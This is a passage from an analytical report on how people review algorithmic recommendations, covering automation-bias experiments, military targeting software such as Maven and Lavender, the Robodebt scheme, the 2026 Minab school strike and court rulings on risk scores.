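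The civilian studies show that people don't always approve what the software recommends. Judges overrule it, but most of the judges whom Angelova and her colleagues studied would have done better to follow its advice, and in Dane County judges with the tool were no more accurate than judges without it. These findings are much more consistent with Green's argument, which never depended on rubber-stamping alone, than with the claim that people approve every recommendation.

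### Cadets and the aircraft task

Military evidence is much scarcer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their experiment as the first direct test of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same experiment in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, and all were aged 25 or under with some university education.

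Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using a guide that showed the wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape to look for. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds, in which the researchers partly or fully hid some of these features. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The description had no bearing on whether the recommendation was right. In some rounds, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

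For the main comparison, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could work out the correct answer from the picture. They counted switching from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
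| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages probably understate how often people followed wrong advice. The number of rounds suggests that they cover every easier round with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those. The last row is a better measure because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. By that measure, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve and the public nearly one time in five.

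The aversion figures are less useful. If half the rounds had correct advice, an aversion rate of 44 per cent of all rounds means that cadets failed to follow correct advice almost nine times out of ten. But cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice, so most of them probably had the right answer before the AI agreed with them. The researchers counted only a change of answer as following advice, and the totals suggest that cadets who started with the right answer and kept it were counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, which the data do not support.

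Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, but whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. The public barely reacted to either description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence, as they are trained to do. This habit is useful if an army's statements about testing are accurate. The label in the experiment was uninformative, and a label used in war could be out of date. Israeli officers reportedly received general approval to use Lavender's lists after a check of several hundred names. This gave them a similar label, which would have been just as reassuring after the army lowered the threshold.

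Part of the gap between the two groups may come from skill. The public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that others have tested. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but scores from five practice rounds are a rough measure of how sure someone feels.

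It is also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from military training, because West Point selects its students, and those in the study knew more about AI than the public sample did. The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became widespread during that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task needs no knowledge of technology, but familiarity with AI's mistakes could still affect how much people trust its advice. Researchers would need to test similar people before and after the training to separate its effect from that of selection.

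The results may also not carry over fully to war. The participants were cadets rather than serving officers, fewer than half of those invited took part, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst who relies on software to find civilians near a target could easily make this error.

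The advice was also wrong about half the time, which probably made people more careful than they would be with a more accurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen 50 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to examine the next one. The cadets' error rate of 8 per cent may underestimate the rate for a system that is right nine times in ten, though such a system would also give them less wrong advice to follow.

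### Simulated drone strikes

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). In two simulations, participants saw a quick series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which it showed. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but participants reversed their answer in most cases when it disagreed with them, which substantially reduced their accuracy.

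Random advice can make people much less accurate when they defer to it. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time without help and gives way in six out of ten disagreements. In every 100 disagreements, the person keeps 28 of 70 right answers and corrects 18 of 30 wrong ones. The total is 46 right answers, compared with about 50 from tossing a coin.

The two studies differ in many ways, including who took part, but participants' ability to check the machine's advice probably explains much of the gap in results. In West Point's easier rounds, participants could compare the aircraft with a guide. In Holbrook's simulations, the marked image had disappeared, and participants had only a faint memory of it to check the robot's opinion against. Deferring to the robot was reasonable if they assumed it had seen the images more clearly, but nobody told them which answers were right, so they couldn't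 discover that its advice was worthless. Similarly, an officer whose army seldom investigates its strikes has little chance to learn whether a machine's recommendations were right.

Distrusting a machine can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Training that only warns officers against trusting machines could make such mistakes more likely. The effect of distrust depends on what the software has recommended. An officer may let a fighter escape by wrongly rejecting a recommendation to attack, or kill civilians by dismissing a correct warning that they are present.

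### What the reviewer knows that the software does not

The distinction that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw between recorded facts (X), relevant facts that only the person can see (U) and noise (ε) helps explain why review works in some settings and fails in others. They write the two predictions as:

software's prediction = f(X)

person's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

The software uses a function f to turn information into a prediction, and the person uses a function g. Software applies f the same way to every case, but a person applies g less consistently, and noise makes the person's predictions worse. Human review therefore improves a decision only if what the person gains from U, or from reading X differently, outweighs this noise and inconsistency.

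Judges often misjudge risk. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, treating high-risk people leniently if the charge was minor and low-risk people harshly if it was serious. In a simulation, the researchers' machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. But the value of human review depends on the tool as well as the reviewer. The Public Safety Assessment, which uses only nine facts, did worse than the judges in Dane County.

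A judge at a bail hearing can get information that the risk-scoring software lacks. The defendant is in the room, a prosecutor and perhaps a defence lawyer describe the case, and the judge can ask why the defendant missed a court date. A defence lawyer has good reason to mention a new job or a mistake in the records. An intelligence analyst may have only the drone video or phone data that the software has already processed. In that case the analyst has almost no additional information, and fatigue and pressure still make their decisions less consistent.

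A person who reviews the same data as the software can still catch its errors if the two make different mistakes. This is likely when they are identifying objects in an image. If Maven has marked a rock as a vehicle, an analyst may see the mistake immediately, because the answer is in the picture and human vision works differently from the software's. It is much less likely when they are judging who someone is. Neither an analyst nor a model can tell from a record of a man changing his phone three times whether he was hiding from surveillance or had lost his home. Review of Maven's detections should therefore catch more errors than review of Lavender's names, unless the person reviewing a name looks for information elsewhere.

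An invented example shows how much a separate source of information can matter. A system lists 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians. Two analysts each review the whole list and correctly approve 95 per cent of the fighters. The first has a separate source, such as an informant in the district, and wrongly approves only 20 civilians. The second rechecks the phone records the system used and wrongly approves 90.

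| | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Names rejected | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate source | 855 | 20 | 125 | 97.7% |
| Same records | 855 | 90 | 55 | 90.5% |

The second analyst examined every name and rejected 55, so an inspector would find no sign of rubber-stamping. But 45 of those 55 people were fighters, so the share of fighters on the list hardly rose. Adding more reviewers who read the same records would help little, which weakens the argument that targeting is safer because several people approve each strike.

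Military analysts can use sources that their software may lack. They can listen to an intercepted conversation, ask for a new drone flight or consult someone who knows the area. Israel's rules require analysts to examine the basis for a suggestion independently, which is the right kind of review. But the court studies cannot show whether analysts do this. Some of Lavender's users reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name, which would be too little time for such a review, though Kahn and colleagues think that account was probably wrong.

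Access to other sources is not enough if reviewers choose badly among them, as many of the bail judges did. An army could find out which facts are worth checking by giving analysts old cases in which it later learned the truth. It could show half of them the software's recommendation, as in Dane County, and compare their errors. No military has published the results of such a test on its own analysts.

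### Civilian harm in Somalia

The Airwars figures for Somalia are among the few public data on what happens to civilians when an army introduces targeting software, which experiments with officers don't measure. Shabibi published an analysis of the figures with the news site The Intercept in November 2026. Strikes and civilian deaths both rose after Maven arrived in December 2017, and the minimum number of deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52.

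The number of strikes rose sharply, but the evidence that each strike became more dangerous to civilians is weaker. Civilians reportedly came to harm in roughly 9 of the 64 strikes in the two years before Maven and at least 31 of the 153 in the two years after. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* points out that several forces operate in Somalia, so researchers may attribute another military's strike to the United States. Airwars has good reason to use broad criteria, because the United States has passed off its own covert strikes as those of others. But if other forces became more active over the period, some of the apparent increase would come from their strikes.

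Any of several other changes could also explain the rise, by leading to more strikes, or riskier ones, without new software. One is President Trump's looser rules for strikes, which The Intercept (2020) dated to March 2017, although the White House would not confirm them. That date is nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under the new rules. Bot Mutiny, summarising Shabibi's article, adds that the administration let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

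There are reasons to suspect that Maven contributed. Its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks, and the number of strikes more than doubled. According to Katrina Manson's book on the programme, the first models correctly detected under 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times under 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who was responsible for integrating Maven into operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. This suggests that the military used new software where it expected errors to do least harm to its operations, but it does not suggest that the software caused particular deaths.

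A comparison over time needs a control group to show what would have happened otherwise. In Dane County, cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a recommendation, so any other change in the court affected both groups equally. In Somalia, the changes, including Maven and looser rules, affected every strike from about the same time. The next best method would be to compare Somalia with a similar place where commanders received the same new rules but not Maven. Suppose the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 14 to 21 per cent in Somalia and from 14 to 20 per cent in the other place. Maven might then account for one percentage point of the rise, and the looser rules for most of the rest. If the share in the other place had stayed at 14 per cent, the evidence that Maven contributed to the rise would be much stronger.

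The same gap in the evidence undermines claims that the software protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Harm in Somalia might have risen even further without it, but Palantir's reply, as Bot Mutiny reports it, included no figures to show this.

Even a study with a proper control group would measure the combined effect of the software and the officers who use it. If harm rose, researchers would still need to find out whether the software had suggested worse targets, officers had checked them less carefully, or the error rate had stayed the same while the number of strikes rose. For each strike, they would need a record of what the software recommended, what else the officer looked at and what investigators later found on the ground.

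The public has only partial records of what AI targeting systems detect and what officers check before a strike. After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the AI system Maven had helped to identify the targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The public does not know what Maven detected before the strike that killed him, or what the officers who approved it checked for themselves.

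## More cases and less time to check each one

Software affects how many decisions an agency makes as well as how it makes them. When analysts or investigators build each case by hand, their time limits the number of cases. Once software builds the cases, each additional one takes almost no extra work, and human review becomes the slowest step. The agency can keep the same number of cases and spend the time saved on checking them, or it can take on more cases.

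If it takes on more, the average time for each is:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes each of them works / number of cases

If 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day and the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they have 12,000 minutes in total, or 12 minutes per target. If two of them must approve each target, each can spend six minutes on it. If the software starts proposing 5,000 targets a day and one approval is enough, a reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each.

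More cases mean more mistakes even when the error rate stays the same, and hurried reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 10 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors when they have 12 minutes per target but only 20 per cent when they have 2.4. At 1,000 targets a day, 40 of the 100 errors get through. At 5,000 a day, 400 of the 500 get through, so five times as many targets produce ten times as many wrongful approvals. To bring the number back to 40, developers would have to cut the software's error rate from 10 to 1 per cent. These catch rates are invented, since no military has published real ones.

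Total harm can rise even when the software is more accurate than the people it replaces. An office that handles 50 cases a year and gets 10 per cent wrong makes five mistakes. If software lets it handle 10,000 cases and get only 2 per cent wrong, it makes 200. The office also gets 9,800 cases right, but that counts in the software's favour only if the extra cases were worth pursuing.

### Robodebt

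Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt between 2015 and 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme compared two sets of records and needed no machine learning. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office held the totals that employers had reported, usually for the whole year. A mismatch between the two could mean that someone had under-reported their income.

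Before the scheme, staff treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report on the system, computers found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff had time to look into about 20,000 of them. An officer would contact the person and could use the department's legal powers to get pay records from the employer. The officer could then work out, fortnight by fortnight, whether the person owed anything.

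Robodebt removed most of this manual checking. The department sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If the person did not reply, or could not produce detailed records, the software divided the income evenly across the period, a method called income averaging.

Averaging a year's income across fortnights gives the wrong answer for anyone whose earnings vary. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The year's income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software treats the student as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit was A$500 and the rules (simplified here) took away 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$450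 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though the student owes nothing. Many people claim benefits because their work is irregular, so the method was least reliable for the people the department used it on.

By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers had previously investigated in a year. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a letter only opened a case, whereas an officer had worked through each of the earlier ones. The department acknowledged in early 2017 that about one in five people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing. At 20,000 letters a week, that is about 4,000 people a week. The one-in-five figure probably understates the errors, because it leaves out people who owed nothing but could not prove it.

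The scheme could run at this volume because it moved the burden of proof to the recipients. They had to find bank statements or payslips that were often several years old, and sometimes the employer had closed. The department could have required employers and banks to provide these records, but recipients could only ask for them. In many cases the department added a 10 per cent fee and passed the debt to private collectors.

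In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone, and it stopped doing so. The following May it promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. In 2021 a court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. It also found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without a change in legislation. They went ahead anyway, and the government had already counted the expected savings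 in its budget, so the volume of cases was not the only cause.

Matching annual totals with fortnightly reports was a reasonable way to choose which records to check, as long as an officer then checked them, but a poor way to identify a debt on its own. Robodebt removed that officer. Armed forces still have an officer approve targets, so Robodebt is not direct evidence about targeting. It is still a warning about what happens if approval becomes so quick that the officer no longer looks for information beyond the software's output.

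### Target numbers from Gaza to Iran

The best-known figures for Israel come from Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the IDF until January 2023. He told the Israeli outlet Ynet that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. Journalists have identified the machine as Gospel. A full year at that rate would produce 730 times as many targets as before, but the war lasted 11 days.

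Those numbers alone do not show that anyone rushed the reviews. Kochavi said the army's targeting directorate had hundreds of officers and soldiers. If 200 of them each worked ten hours a day and reviewed 100 targets a day between them, they could spend a combined 20 hours on each target.

The American figures are more worrying because the number of staff fell. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, could match the output of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of 2,000. Many of the 2,000 presumably found data and copied it between systems, and cutting that work need not weaken the checks. But the corps also aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give 20 people an average of 72 seconds of one person's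 time for each decision.

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one user could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. At those rates, each target gets 45 seconds instead of two minutes, so approvals were already quick without AI. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on an interview with Manson, reports that Maven's capacity has since risen from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after developers added large language models. Manson warned that this increase was eroding the ability to cross-check.

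The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The table combines figures from *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

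| Force and period | Reported number | Average targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 targets | More than 1,000 |
| United States, to about 11 March | 5,500 targets | About 460 |
| United States, first month | 13,000 targets | About 430 |
| Israel, to about 11 March | More than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets | About 280 |

The United States had compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, so in principle analysts had years to check them, and dividing the first day's working hours by 1,000 would not give the review time. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A high volume of targets is most likely to weaken this last check, because a large opening attack requires reviewers to recheck the whole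 list at once.

By July the campaign was short of targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. An army in that position has to stop, strike the same places again or find new targets, and the new ones may be less certain than those it chose first. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. He also thought that officers had far too little time to review each target and so lacked meaningful control. Witnesses made a similar argument to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

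### The 20-second reviews in Gaza

One of +972 Magazine's sources reported spending 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, which is the most quoted figure for review time. Reviewing all 37,000 names at that speed would take about 206 hours, which twenty officers working ten hours a day could finish in little more than a day.

The same officers could have given every name ten minutes and finished in about a month. The source also spoke of reviewing dozens of targets a day, but 36 reviews of 20 seconds take only 12 minutes. So if the account is accurate, the number of names does not explain why the reviews were so short. The officers may have had other work or commanders who wanted targets immediately, or they may have thought that looking longer was pointless. The last explanation fits the source's statement that he contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. In that case, hiring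 more reviewers would have changed little. The army would have had to give reviewers other information to check and a reason to think that a rejection would count.

The IDF disputes this account, pointing to its rules on independent review, and Kahn and colleagues, writing two years later, also doubted it. It came from anonymous officers, who could describe their own work but not the practice of the whole army. The 20 seconds may also cover only one step, with other staff spending longer on finding the man and estimating how many civilians were near him. That would make the whole process less hasty, but it would help a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked only if one of those later steps checked again who he was.

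### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, which American missiles hit on the first morning of the Iran war, is a much better documented case of a target that passed several reviews. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

According to CNN reporting summarized in Reed (2026), *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*, satellite images showed by 2016 that the school had its own entrance and was fenced off from the Revolutionary Guard naval base it had once been part of. The American target database still listed the site as a military facility.

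In 2019 an analyst noticed that a site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to press reports described in a letter to the Pentagon from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020 government auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

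Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target, and asked what procedure exists for an analyst who has doubts (Kaine 2026). If each of five reviews had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching an error, the error would survive all five about 3 per cent of the time. But if all five reviewers compare the target with the same outdated file, the error survives as often as it would after one review.

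The military had another chance to catch the mistake shortly before the war. Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists.

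The delay might have been short. If 300 of the first 1,000 targets carried such a warning and each took an hour to recheck, 20 reviewers working ten hours a day could have finished in a day and a half. The real numbers are not public, and some checks would have needed new satellite images. But the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, and the United States chose when to start it, unlike an officer who has to fire before a target escapes.

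American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for this check. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work.

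Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had recently cut staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office for protecting civilians that Congress had ordered in 2022. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the cuts halted the office's work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Its source is Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the office, who said that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. Bryant had an interest in defending the office, but he told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards, under which old imagery should only be the start of a check. On that view, ordinary procedures should have caught the error even without a specialist office.

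The attack on Iran began at about 9.45 a.m. local time. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children, some of whom had already left when the missiles struck. Amnesty International (2026) cites the provincial governor's statement that the missiles struck at 10.45. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used accurate guided weapons that had not gone astray. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

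Counts of the dead vary. On 1 March Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths, and soon afterwards 168. Iranian authorities told The New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died. In July Cohen (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) attributed a count of 168 children and 14 adults to state media. Airwars (2026) has the best-documented count, which on 8 October was a minimum of 157 killed and 95 wounded. By July it had identified the 157 individually: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, including 123 children.

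### Old data or too much trust in the software

Many critics blamed AI soon after the strike, but Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed human error. They said analysts missed the changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Reuters later found the school in Iranian business listings. The sources thought AI might well have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new images or search the internet for every address on a list. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also attributes the strike to faulty historical data.

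In September 2026 Bloomberg published a different account from people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site.

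The two accounts agree about the old record and differ mainly over what happened next. Bloomberg's deserves more weight on that point because its sources took part in the review, whereas Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike. Both rely on unnamed people, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers, which is closer to the two accounts combined than to either one alone.

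The school would still have been in the database without Maven, and officers working by hand might have struck it too. Maven apparently turned an outdated entry into a current recommendation, which may have made the entry look recently checked. The people who received the recommendation also had less reason to open the underlying file, because the system had already assembled the list. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

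Some early speculation concerned Claude, Anthropic's language model. Defense One (2026) explains that Claude was one part of the Maven system. Albergotti says Claude's job was to scan and summarise documents, while The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that Claude helped recommend the school.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon has published nothing to confirm this, though Bloomberg's account does not contradict it. Human approval would still not solve the main problem, because a commander who sees a site labelled as a naval base, with nothing on the screen to suggest children are there, will judge it as a naval base.

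Albergotti's description of normal practice suggests why AI tools did not catch the error either. If reviewers noticed something odd about a target, they would use computer vision to compare the images more closely. The tool therefore examined only targets that a person already doubted, and a wrong record that looked ordinary would never reach it. Running the comparison on every target would avoid this, and software can do such repetitive checks cheaply at high volume.

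According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

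These changes address the fault that Albergotti's sources identified. They do less about the one CNN reported, because the earlier platform already showed a warning that the intelligence was old, and commanders bypassed it. More flags could make this worse. If Maven flagged 200 targets in a list of 1,000 and 195 of the flags turned out to be unfounded, officers in a hurry would soon learn to dismiss them. A rule that removes a flagged target from the list until a named person has resolved the flag would be harder to ignore, but it would slow the campaign. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct the official database, so an analyst who discovers another school still has to get someone to change the record.

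## When the law treats advice as the decision

Under a formal legal test, a decision belongs to whoever has the authority to sign it, so an officer who approves a strike has made the decision even if software chose the target and the approval took seconds. A functional test counts the score itself as a decision if the outcome depends heavily on it, and legal duties then fall on the people who produce the score. If the formal test applies, any human signature takes a case outside a law against automated decisions, and the person affected loses that law's protection.

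### The judge's own account in *Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement still let the judge consider them.

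The sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. His two sentences totaled eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

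Loomis asked for a new hearing, arguing that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the developer, kept its method secret, that the score described a group of similar offenders rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It said that he could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the assessment, that a judge with other information could still sentence him as an individual, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate for both men and women.

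But the court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. It can be one factor in choosing low-risk offenders to keep out of prison, in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and in setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not settle the question of supervision by itself. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings that:

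- the developer has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
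- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. An offender who cannot live safely under supervision will usually go to prison, so a score that informs the judgment about supervision also informs the decision to imprison. The remaining difference is how much weight the judge gives the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

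The rule is partly functional, since it forbids a score from determining the outcome, but the court enforced it in a formal way. It accepted the judge's statement at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. This may well be true, as Loomis did not argue that the other reasons were too weak to support the sentence, but a judge who has seen a score cannot go back and decide the case without it.

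The Dane County bail trial, held in the same state, shows why such a statement proves little. On net, seeing the tool's recommendation changed only about six decisions in 100. A judge who said the tool made no difference in a given case would therefore probably be right, but could not tell which six cases were the exceptions.

The justices also did not fully understand how COMPAS works. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers about it and received few answers. Yet the majority had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. That is a stronger safeguard than a printed warning, which a judge can ignore, though judges could learn to recite a standard explanation.

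### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) judged credit scores by how they function in practice. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

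OQ complained to the regional data protection authority, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU. The question was whether the score fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

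In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU applied these conditions to credit scoring. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. The calculation was automated, and its effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender drew strongly on it.

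The judges were worried that two organisations could avoid Article 22 if one calculated the score and the other acted on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The ruling does not ban credit scores. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if national or EU law authorises it and provides safeguards. If none of these conditions is met, the decision is unlawful, even if the person never objects.

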